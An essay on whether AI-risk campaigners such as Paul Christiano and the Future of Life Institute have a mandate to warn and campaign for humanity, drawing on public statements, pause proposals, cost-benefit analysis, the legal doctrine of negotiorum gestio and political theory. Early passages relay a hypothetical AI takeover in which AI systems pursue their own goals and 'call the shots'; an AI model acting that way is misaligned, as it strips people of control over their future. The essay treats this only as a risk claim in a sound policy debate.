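# Whether a shared interest in survival entitles anyone to warn and campaign on humanity's behalf about AI

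## What a mandate is, and what AI extinction warnings ask for

Some researchers and campaigners warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or take control of the world from humans, and critics ask who gave them the right to speak for everyone. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". No electorate or public body had asked him to give this warning.

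The usual defence is that nearly everyone wants to survive, so a warning about survival needs nobody's permission. Critics answer that a shared wish to survive doesn't settle how likely the danger is, how it ranks against other problems, which remedy to choose or who pays for it, all of which they consider political choices. The dispute now has practical consequences. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development on a single Saturday in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

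Christiano is well placed to speak about this. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and later ran AI safety work for the US government. In his first lecture, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and one person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition of a takeover does not require it. So his warning is more about existential risk, which includes permanent ruin short of extinction, than about extinction risk, the chance that all humans die.

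Wells wrote in the piece's subtitle that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had made a different claim, telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The most likely of many causes can still have a probability below 50%. Reporting on nearly every public statement about AI risk makes similar small changes in meaning, and they matter to anyone asking what the speakers took it on themselves to demand.

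### Mandate, advocacy, representation, legitimacy

A *mandate* is authority to act or speak for others that they have given by election, appointment or agreement. A member of parliament has one from voters, and a union negotiator has one from the union's members. Christiano had only an invitation to speak, and did not claim more. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as host and an insurance company among the sponsors. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the maker of ChatGPT. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he stressed in a podcast a week later that he spoke as a private citizen and was not reporting the board's views.

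*Advocacy* is trying to change public opinion or policy by argument, campaigning or lobbying. People constantly do it without a mandate, for whales or for lower taxes. *Representation* is speaking or acting for others while claiming to carry their interests or wishes, and here the lack of a mandate starts to look like a problem. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether it accepted their work, and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." His institute had polled only Americans. An advocate could have made the same argument against superintelligence without reporting humanity's answer, but anyone who reports that answer is claiming to represent humanity.

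*Legitimacy* is what makes a use of influence or power rightful, as distinct from correct or effective. A stranger who breaks into a house and fixes its dangerous wiring may be right about the wiring and still have had no right to be there. By the same distinction, a warning about AI can be correct even if the person giving it has no mandate. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported in September 2026 that President Trump, who holds a mandate from American voters, blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI. His election gives him the right to sign or veto a law on the subject, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk. Christiano's lack of any office is likewise not evidence against his estimate.

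The argument from survival also depends on the difference between an *interest*, which is what is good for a person whether or not they want it, and a *preference*, which is what they want. A patient who doesn't know they have a blood clot has an interest in its removal but no preference about it. In its simplest form, the argument appeals to interests, so it can cover billions of people who have never thought about AI. Petitions and polls record preferences. Someone who argues from the interest in survival to a policy is speaking for people who might well want something else if asked.

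### Warning, recommending, compelling

Campaigners and their critics both often fail to distinguish three acts: saying that a danger exists, recommending a remedy, and compelling others to accept it. For example, the headline of the campaign group ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, attributes to top experts the view that AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war. In the next line, ControlAI claims that "we can prevent this risk" by prohibiting superintelligent AI. That second claim needs much more argument, because an expert could accept the headline and still think that a prohibition would fail or make things worse.

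A warning is a claim about the world. The speaker owes evidence for it and should be honest about how confident they are, and the hearer remains free to check it, argue with it or ignore it. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. If he were wrong by a factor of ten, he would only have frightened his listeners, which is a real harm but a modest one compared with what a mistaken law can do.

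In the same interview, Christiano also argued that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft: "I think they should stop that right now." By Constantin's account, he gave three reasons. "Extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, fixing the security would take months and possibly a year, and if the companies raced on and later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and overtake them. Any of these claims could be wrong even if the 10% estimate is right. Christiano conceded that few people share his view. David Sacks, a former Trump official, is also concerned about foreign adversaries but gives the opposite advice. Berkowitz reports that he is among those who argue that a slowdown merely lets less scrupulous rivals catch up. A recommendation therefore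 needs all the support that the warning needed, plus an argument that the remedy would work and do more good than harm.

Compelling means that people who reject both the warning and the remedy must comply anyway. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists "need to warn us" before Congress would regulate the industry. In her question, engineers and scientists supply the warning, and legislators, who have a mandate, supply the force. Whoever compels must be able to defend the diagnosis and the remedy and, unlike someone giving a lecture, must also have the authority to bind people who dispute them.

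The ordering holds only when comparing actions that concern the same danger and the same remedy. Across different cases, a warning can do more harm than a rule. For example, a false cry of fire in a packed hall can do more damage than a law that makes companies report accidents.

Petitions for a ban are harder to place in this scheme. Signing one is advocacy, however drastic the request, because it compels nobody. But the signatories are recommending that governments use compulsion, and if the campaign succeeds, people who never agreed will live under the result. Much of the disagreement about mandates arises because defenders of the campaigners look only at the act of signing, while critics look only at what governments are being asked to do.

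### Three public statements by their wording

The three best-known statements on AI risk ask for different things. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and of losing control of civilisation, though it does not use the word "extinction". Most of the letter recommends actions for companies to take, but if the laboratories would not pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium."

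The signatories also questioned the developers' mandate, writing that decisions about whether to build minds that might replace humans "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Nobody had elected the letter's drafters either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting a few AI scientists and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute added that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent". A signature gives a limited mandate, since the signer has agreed to something, but it covers only one text and one person. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but no general pause followed.

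On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and put that danger in the same group as pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The statement names no remedy and no addressee, which helps explain how the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it together with some of their critics. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was stronger. It described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", while the statement lists both risks as priorities without calling them equal in size.

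The sentence goes slightly further than a bare warning but falls far short of a request for a law. The blogger thezvi, who signed it, describes it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as a statement of principles and in no sense a call for any particular law. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) focused on the words "global priority". They argued that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems, and that other risks from AI were as important and far more urgent. They have a point about the wording, because "should be a priority" is a claim about where attention should go, and attention given to one problem is not available for another.

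Seth Lazar, a philosopher and one of those three critics, had signed the pause letter two months earlier, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). So a person can back a drastic remedy while rejecting the best-known warning, which suggests that the three acts are not simply degrees of alarm. A pause can appeal to people who worry about concentrated corporate power but give little weight to the risk of extinction.

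The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, asks only for compulsion. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project also had "strong public buy-in". Extinction appears only in a preamble, at the end of a list that begins with economic obsolescence. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

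Signatories have described this text in milder terms than its wording suggests. In Hardin's press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and presented it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping everyone everywhere would take a global body with enormous power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was far easier to restrict. thezvi, who recounts the exchange, sides with Tegmark, who seems right that people can demand a ban before its terms are drafted. But the more terms a campaign leaves undefined, the less its signatures can count as consent to the law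 a legislature later writes.

Judged by the kind of act requested, the 2025 call is the most demanding of the three. thezvi nonetheless places it between the other two, because the pause letter would have stopped work at once, while the prohibition would apply only to projects that might plausibly produce superintelligence. In 2025 the statement's loudest opponents thought such projects were years away. But in November 2026 Christiano told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If he is even roughly right, the prohibition would bind the leading companies almost immediately, and the 2025 call no longer belongs between the other two.

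The statements of 2026 come mostly from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, although ABC11 reported the statement under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive did ask for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing "We must slow the pace" (Amodei, 2026). By November, he was proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Campaigners are asked what entitles them to act, and Amodei faced the same question even though he runs an AI developer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted much of his diagnosis but asked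 why the industry should police itself.

### What a pause and compute controls involve

A *pause* is a temporary or conditional halt to developing AI above some level of capability. It differs from the slowdown that several executives now favour. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said "pacing" does not mean stopping. A pause requires a line between permitted and forbidden work, but capability is hard to measure before a system exists. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, with the pause applying above a threshold. In its letter, the institute also required that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, since a company that stops alone loses its place to a rival.

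*Compute controls* are legal limits on the chips and data centres that developers use to train or run advanced AI. In *#TeamHuman*, the online campaign Team Human calls on governments to track and guard specialised AI chips as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, with an international watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hardware is attractive to regulate because it is hard to hide. Tens of thousands of chips need a building and a large supply of electricity, while an algorithm fits on a memory stick. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a fixed limit on computation restricts developers less as research goes on. A register of chips also would not enforce the pause that Christiano wants on the algorithms themselves.

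The two remedies also differ in whom they bind. According to Constantin, Christiano thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, and a pause by agreement binds only the companies that agree. Compute controls are law from the start, and they also bind chip makers and data-centre owners who may never have trained a model.

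## The case that a shared stake in survival authorises anyone to warn

Campaigners usually compress the argument from survival into a sentence or two. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone alive has an interest in not being killed.
2. Human extinction would harm everyone.
3. A person may act for others when their interest is plain and asking them first is impractical.
4. So anyone may warn of extinction on everyone's behalf.

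The argument doesn't depend on the speaker being an expert or on any theory about future generations. Its premises are about extinction, not AI, so someone who thinks AI is harmless could accept all of it. This also means the argument doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

The conclusion is ambiguous, because acting on someone's behalf can mean acting for their good or, in a stronger sense, acting in their name. A woman who pulls a stranger's child out of a river acts for the child's good. A lawyer who signs a settlement acts in the client's name, and the signature binds the client. The premises give decent support to warning people for their own good, which some defenders of campaigners think needs no authority at all. The claim that anyone may warn in everyone's name is stronger, and it depends almost entirely on how far the permission to act for others extends.

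### Lawyers whose clients do not exist yet

John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, studied people who have to face this problem in their daily work. For *Existential Advocacy* (2024), he spent three years among lawyers and policy advocates who try to reduce existential risk, and interviewed 53 of them. Over five months he also sat in on 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, a non-profit founded in 2020 by students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School. He discloses that he came to agree with much of what he heard and began contributing to the group's strategy discussions. Because he was sympathetic to the advocates, the doubts he recorded among them deserve more weight than his praise for them.

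In the most ambitious version of the argument from survival, one interviewee called the effort in some ways "the most inclusive movement, because it's trying to preserve everything", and thought it vital to every person alive and every future person. But "inclusive" describes who would benefit, not who has a say. A vaccination programme run by three officials could be inclusive in the same way. Bliss found that the community itself was disproportionately white, male and educated at elite universities, although the Legal Priorities Project had members from several continents. Participants told him that some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because the proposals drew attention away from problems their people already had.

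A Kenyan member of the project ran an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi. At first, some found concern for the far future "almost ridiculous", given the poverty, hunger and corruption around them. By the end, according to the organiser's own survey, the students rated people in the far future as the cause that deserved the most concern. So the case can persuade people far from Oxford, where it took shape. However, sixty law students on a fellowship are a poor sample of Kenyans, and if they needed eleven weeks of persuading, nobody could have assumed beforehand that they would agree.

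Most of these advocates saw future generations as their main constituency. They couldn't ask future people what they wanted, so they looked for things that were safe to presume. One suggestion was basic needs, meaning the necessities of survival and a minimum level of well-being. Another was what they called optionality, which meant avoiding irreversible changes so that later generations can choose for themselves. Both are sensible, because people with almost any values will want food and the freedom to change course, but they are too general to pick out a remedy. Extinction would close off every option, but a permanent world body with the power to stop AI research might also be hard to undo.

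The advocates also discussed whom they answered to. A group with living constituents gets direct feedback from them, but people working for future generations get none. One advocate argued that they must therefore rely on "internal accountability", meaning the integrity of their own moral reasoning and their commitment to doing the most good. Some colleagues worried that such a distant constituency would let them favour their own interests without noticing. To guard against this, they reminded themselves that $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could have saved a child's life today. That reminder is useful, but it still leaves the advocates to judge their own conduct.

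Some participants denied that they "represent" future generations. They thought representation implies a fiduciary relationship, a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's to a client, and they could not see how to have one with people who can't communicate. Most of the group still wanted to be accountable, including to people alive now, though one interviewee thought it could be "almost irresponsible" to follow the prevailing values of present humans, who tend to overlook improbable dangers. This last view fits badly with the argument from survival, because an advocate who relies on everyone's obvious agreement can't then attribute disagreement to bias.

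### What living people would lose

A single event that killed everybody would harm everyone alive. But humanity could also die out slowly, or after everyone now living has died of other causes, and a ninety-year-old woman has few years to lose either way. The claim that she has a stake in whether humanity continues requires a wider account of harm.

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asked his audience to suppose that they would each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He thought most people would be deeply dismayed, even though they wouldn't be there to see it, and that many of their projects would start to look pointless. Few would react by working out whether the joy and suffering about to end were good or bad on balance. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and even one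 found tomorrow would help people only until the asteroid arrived. The same goes for any project whose success lies far in the future, or whose value comes from helping many people over a long time, which includes much of science, political activism and institution-building.

Part of the dismay would be about the violent deaths of one's own family, which would be terrible even if the rest of humanity survived. Scheffler removes that part with a second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no more children are born but nobody dies early. According to a lecture handout published by MIT OpenCourseWare, people in this scenario lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature. This is a novelist's guess about how people would react, and Scheffler concedes that such conjectures are "of questionable reliability". Someone whose life revolves around friends and gardening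 might lose much less than a cancer researcher.

Still, if Scheffler is broadly right, people have a stake in humanity's future that goes beyond their own survival. This partly supports warnings of an AI takeover that leaves people alive, which an interest in not being killed wouldn't cover. But Scheffler was writing about whether human life goes on, and that could continue after a takeover, with humans no longer in charge. To cover this case, the argument needs the further claim that projects such as political reform also lose their point when humans no longer decide anything.

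By "we", Scheffler meant himself and whoever shares his attitudes, starting with people who, like him, don't expect to live on after death. He compared this to a suggestion by the philosopher David Lewis that a speaker can begin with a claim about all mankind and narrow it to smaller groups if someone proves it false. Scheffler was more willing to narrow his claim than Lewis was. His lecture therefore supports the claim that extinction would harm a great many people in a way they may not have noticed, but not the claim that it would harm everyone, which some people also dispute on other grounds. Campaigners could use "we" as he does, provided they narrow it when somebody objects.

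### A calculation that leaves out the far future

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that people's shared interest in survival is worth a substantial amount of their own money. They begin with a weakness in the usual case for preventing extinction, which relies on the enormous number of future people who would never live. Many people don't accept that this would be an overwhelming loss. A government that did accept it would have reason to impose extreme costs on living voters for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose their support. So they use the ordinary cost-benefit method that US agencies apply to road safety.

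They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. Since the world population is below 9 billion, such an event would kill more than half of all people. An average American therefore has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

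Next they list measures that the US government could take, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit works out as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
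- The benefit might arrive only at the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

The value placed on a life here comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, or the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. These choices matter for the argument from survival because they are evidence of what people would agree to, independent of a campaigner's opinion of what is good for them.

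The least certain input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that, in a huge set of possible worlds that fit our evidence about this one, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and by their own figures the package's benefits to Americans alive today would not cover its cost if the true reduction were below about 0.08 points.

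AI is also a small part of the package. Most of the money would go on pandemics, and at most about $10 billion on AI. By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion would repay living Americans if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by only 1 in 50,000, so even a firm sceptic about AI risk might think it worth spending. But the money would fund AI safety research and work on rules and institutions, not a pause or compute controls. According to the paper, paying researchers to do other work in order to slow down dangerous technologies could place too great a burden on people alive today, and very cautious regulation might deprive them of new cures.

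This calculation therefore gives good support to a warning that ends in a request for research money, but a demand for a ban would need a new calculation that includes the cost of the ban. The result might favour a ban. Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover in the next year alone is several times the risk that Shulman and Thornley assign to all three dangers together over the decade, although a takeover is not the same as 5 billion deaths.

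### Looking after an absent neighbour's house

The claim that a person may act for others without asking has a long history in law. Roman lawyers called this *negotiorum gestio*. In *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, Jansen (2012) traces how later lawyers interpreted it. In a typical case, a neighbour secures a dilapidated house while its owner is away. The neighbour can claim back expenses from the owner, who can demand an account of what the neighbour did, anything the neighbour gained, and damages for bad management.

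From the eighteenth century, lawyers explained these duties as a kind of fictitious contract, in which the law presumes the owner's consent. Economists have since described a "hypothetical contract", which the two sides would have made if they could have reached each other more easily. This is very close to the premise that campaigners need, and its conditions show how much that premise can justify.

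The intervention must be useful. Courts judge this by objective standards, so a neighbour who carefully but wrongly concludes that the house needs propping up can't recover the cost. The presumed-consent explanation of the doctrine also limited it to preventing harm, because, as Jansen puts it, nobody has to tolerate interference that is "merely useful". Warning about extinction is clearly an attempt to prevent harm, but campaigning to steer AI towards one's own idea of a good society is not, even if the campaigner is right that most people would enjoy living in it.

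The intervention must also fit what the owner wants. Under the German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation*, the person stepping in must serve the owner's interests "in view of the real or presumed will of the principal". If they should have realised that the owner would object, they must pay for any resulting damage, even if they did the job well. Lecture notes from Korea University describe a similar rule in Korean law, under which an intervener who goes against the owner's presumed wishes can't use the absence of fault as a defence.

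We can safely presume that people want to hear about a threat to their lives, but it's much less safe to presume that they want a particular remedy. A neighbour who may prop up the owner's roof may not sell the owner's furniture to pay for a new one. A presumption is also only a substitute for an answer, and many people have already given conflicting answers on whether to ban superintelligence. Roman lawyers designed these rules for private affairs, where there is usually somebody whose wishes settle the matter, whereas a campaigner for humanity acts for eight billion people whose wishes conflict.

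German law allows an intervener to override an objection in some cases, for example when the owner would otherwise fail to fulfil a public-interest duty in time. Campaigners might invoke this exception, but they would first have to show that AI companies or governments already have a duty to prevent extinction. A shared interest in survival doesn't establish that duty by itself.

The neighbour must also tell the owner as soon as possible and, unless delay is dangerous, wait for the owner's decision. A public warning looks much more like telling the owner than like making the repair. Nobody needs presumed consent to tell an owner that the roof is about to fall in, since that is how the neighbour finds out what the owner wants. So the doctrine supports warnings very strongly, but gives the person warning no authority over what happens next. Campaigners who follow it can repeat the warning and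 argue for a remedy as loudly as they like, but they can't go on presuming everyone's consent to the remedy once people are able to answer.

People can also answer for themselves, unlike someone who is away from home. Nobody can consult eight billion people before giving a lecture, but parliaments, elections and opinion polls exist, and a law on AI takes months to pass anyway, which leaves time to use them. The exception for dangerous delay is harder to dismiss if Christiano is right about the coming year, because there may then be no time for a long public consultation. Even so, only governments can do most of what campaigners want, so campaigners have to ask somebody with a mandate, however urgent the matter is.

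Danger also lowers the standard of care. Under the German Civil Code, someone who steps in to avert a danger is liable only for deliberate harm and gross negligence. That seems about right for warnings, because it forgives an honest mistake about the odds but not a reckless one. Some of the advocates in Bliss's study said that they often played down their uncertainty when trying to persuade people. One said that policymakers dislike the language of probabilities and that "you need to speak a different dialect with them". Plain speaking is fine, but if a neighbour thinks a roof has a one in ten chance of collapsing and tells the owner that it is collapsing, the owner can't make a sensible decision.

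The duties to report and to hand over gains would be awkward for some of the people now giving warnings. Nobody expects a charity to surrender its donations to humanity, but it could fairly publish its funders and results instead. An AI executive who calls for a slowdown is in a harder position if the slowdown would protect the company's lead. Jansen explains that in most European legal systems, the owner's claims hold whatever the intervener's motives and whether or not the intervention was justified, because owners need even more protection from selfish interveners than from kind ones. By analogy, anyone who claims to act for all of humanity owes people an account of what they did, even if the argument from survival fails. "Internal accountability" would not meet this duty where living people are concerned, because the account must go to the owner.

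Legal systems disagree about whether this permission exists. The Austrian code starts from the principle that interfering in another person's affairs is normally unlawful. Lorenzen, in *The Negotiorum Gestio in Roman and Modern Civil Law*, describes an Anglo-American rule under which an uninvited intervener must pay for any damage and usually gets nothing in return. Sheehan (2008), in *Negotiorum Gestio a Civilian Concept in the Common Law*, replies that English law recognises a version of the doctrine and lets interveners recover their expenses. Since lawyers disagree even about intervening to fix a neighbour's roof, campaigners can't assume that every society accepts the premise as common sense.

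Even where the doctrine is strong, it mostly determines who owes what to whom afterwards. A neighbour who has every right to prop up the roof may still have no power to make contracts in the owner's name. Jansen reports that some legal systems in the French tradition have recognised such a power since the nineteenth century, but only for justified interventions, and that it remains controversial.

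## The case that advocates need no mandate because they do not govern

Some defenders of the campaigners think a warning needs no permission, because people are generally free to speak. Those who argue from survival assume that it does need permission, and try to show that a shared interest in survival provides it.

This freedom to speak doesn't depend on the subject or on being right. It covers a warning about extinction, a complaint about parking and a lecture arguing that AI is harmless. If a shared interest in survival were what entitled people to speak about AI, those who raise the alarm would have a right to speak that sceptics lacked. It would be odd to give only one side that right before they had debated who is correct.

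Freedom of speech also gives campaigners less than they would have if the argument from survival succeeded. It protects them from being silenced, but it doesn't oblige anyone to listen or entitle them to speak for everyone. They warn in their own names, as Christiano did. The freedom covers speeches and petitions but not, for example, blocking the gates of a laboratory.

### Experts, bosses and witnesses

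In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and argues that expertise doesn't confer it. He calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies to anyone who commits it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon, for example, may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

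Estlund's reason is that people may not recognise an expert as one. If one religion is true, its believers know best, but atheists don't realise this, and Estlund thinks it would be wrong to coerce them on the basis of its doctrines. He thinks objections from crazy or vicious points of view, such as a Nazi's, carry no moral weight, so not everyone has a veto. But a point of view can count even if it is mistaken. Someone who has read the arguments about AI and thinks the risk is tiny is neither crazy nor vicious, so by this standard their objection to a ban counts even if they are wrong.

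Estlund admitted in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, that majorities also boss people around, but added that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". This is a fair point against rule by numbers alone, but Estlund doesn't think numbers, or even fairness, are enough to justify democracy, since flipping a coin would be just as fair and much cheaper. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where the verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials better than chance at finding the truth.

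The jury also shows why a campaigner may not need a mandate. Estlund is writing about states, but the natural converse of his definition of authority is that someone who doesn't claim to be boss needs no authorisation. Jurors need proper appointment because their verdict binds people, but a researcher who tells the public that AI may kill them is acting as a witness. Nobody elects witnesses, and a trial that heard only elected ones would be worse at finding the truth.

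Some campaigners might want more than this. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) argues that an authority may bind people who never agreed to it if refusing to agree would have been morally wrong. Campaigners might say it would be wrong to refuse consent to people who can prevent extinction. But Estlund applies the idea to arrangements like courts and democratic legislatures, which people with very different views can all recognise as reasonably good at reaching right answers. A self-selected group of AI experts lacks that recognition.

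The comparison with a witness fails when the witness also chooses the other witnesses and drafts the verdict. Well-connected campaigners sometimes do something close to this, which weakens the defence that they hold no office.

### Why Rubenstein sets representation aside

In 2000 *The Economist* asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" The question implies that only an election can make someone a representative. Saward (2006) rejected that view in *The Representative Claim*, arguing that representation is a claim that many kinds of political actors make rather than a fact that elections produce. In Zieliński's (2024) summary, someone making such a claim presents an audience with both a representative and the thing represented. Aguirre did this when he reported that humanity found the work of AI developers unacceptable. In *Making Representations*, Saward argues that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy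 if an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. So an unelected campaigner could in principle be a legitimate representative.

In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein thinks this is usually the wrong thing to test. She writes about international non-governmental organisations, mostly based in rich countries, that campaign on war, disaster and poverty elsewhere, but she suspects that some of her arguments also apply to other actors.

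She begins by noting that it is hard to say when campaigners are representing anyone. If it depends on what they say about themselves, they can escape criticism by denying it, and most do. In a survey she cites, fewer than 10% of the organisations claimed to speak for the global South or its organisations. If it depends on what the audience believes, campaigners have no say in the standards that apply to them. A third test is whether they have described a group's interests or wishes to somebody else, but this can usually also be fairly described as stating facts or joining a public debate. Critics and campaigners can therefore argue for years about the word "representation" without discussing a campaign's effects.

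Campaigners also brief other organisations, press politicians to keep their promises and change who takes part in a debate. None of this is representation, so a test of how well they represent people doesn't measure it.

Even when advocates clearly are representing someone, Rubenstein argues, they are often second-best at it. They tend to know less than local groups about conditions on the ground, and the people they affect can't penalise them. She quotes the development writer Michael Edwards, who asked what would happen if the organisations protesting about trade were wrong. Farmers who had never heard of them would suffer for the mistake. Unlike a good member of parliament, who should represent constituents as well as possible, a second-best representative should often step back and help someone better placed to speak.

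Many of these organisations prefer to call themselves partners of the people they help. Rubenstein rejects that description too, partly because it conveys little about the inequality between organisations that have money and those that need it. She says they hold "quasi-governmental power", the power to shape what coercive institutions do, directly or by influencing public opinion. They have more of it than a lone Good Samaritan and less than a well-functioning democratic state. She judges them mainly by whether they misuse this power.

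This definition weakens the claim that advocates do not govern. An unknown blogger has almost no governmental power in Rubenstein's sense, but a group that senators consult has some, and even a lecture counts to the extent it moves public opinion. She concludes that influential groups have duties, and that winning an election wouldn't be the only way, or always the best way, to meet them. She doesn't infer that these groups need a mandate.

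### The conflict-minerals law

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a reform of financial regulation that President Obama signed on 21 July 2010, required companies to show that the minerals in their products either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two campaign groups, ENOUGH from the US and Global Witness from Britain, led support for the provision. By Rubenstein's account, they wrote it with the activist John Prendergast. The groups also helped to shape the list of speakers at the US financial regulator's public discussion in October 2011 on how to implement it.

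Before the law passed, academics and activists in both countries had warned that mining companies would leave rather than bear the cost of complying, and that tens of thousands of Congolese miners would lose their jobs. They also argued that the law would do little to reduce the violence, because the mineral trade was only a minor cause of it. Rubenstein judges that these predictions largely came true. Congolese civil society organisations estimated that the law had significantly harmed between 5 and 12 million people, counting miners and their dependants.

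ENOUGH disputed this assessment and said it "wasn't involved" in the 2011 event, although several of its staff attended. Rubenstein gives more weight to the critics, partly because both groups had economic and institutional incentives to believe that minerals were driving the war. Those incentives are a reason to check the groups' claims, but the claims could still be right. Much of her evidence comes from blog posts and other unpublished work, none of it later than 2013, and she accepts that new information could prove her assessment wrong. Most of her argument would still hold if it did, because only one of the four misuses of power she describes depends on the law having done harm.

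The principle against significantly undermining the basic interests of poor and marginalised people has two parts. Campaigners should not do this to any such person, and the expected benefits of their work to poor and marginalised groups should outweigh the expected harms. Because results are hard to judge, Rubenstein considers whether careful research could stand in for a good result. She notes that Global Witness's website carried seemingly extensive research, including a survey of seven mining communities. However, she dates the survey to August 2012, two years after the law passed, so it can't show that the group did careful research beforehand.

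Another misuse is displacement, taking the place of the people affected or of those with a better claim to speak for them. If critics accuse ENOUGH of representing the miners badly, it can reply that it never claimed to represent them. That reply doesn't answer a charge of displacement, because the duty not to block other speakers applies whatever role a campaigner claims. The Congolese experts who went unheard might have improved the law, and their organisations lost a chance to gain experience and contacts. Rubenstein also thinks that taking part in such decisions has value in itself. She holds that campaigners should minimise displacement, but recognises that it can happen by accident. In 2011, Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations published a critical report on Ghana's health insurance scheme, and the World Bank kept calling it "the Oxfam report".

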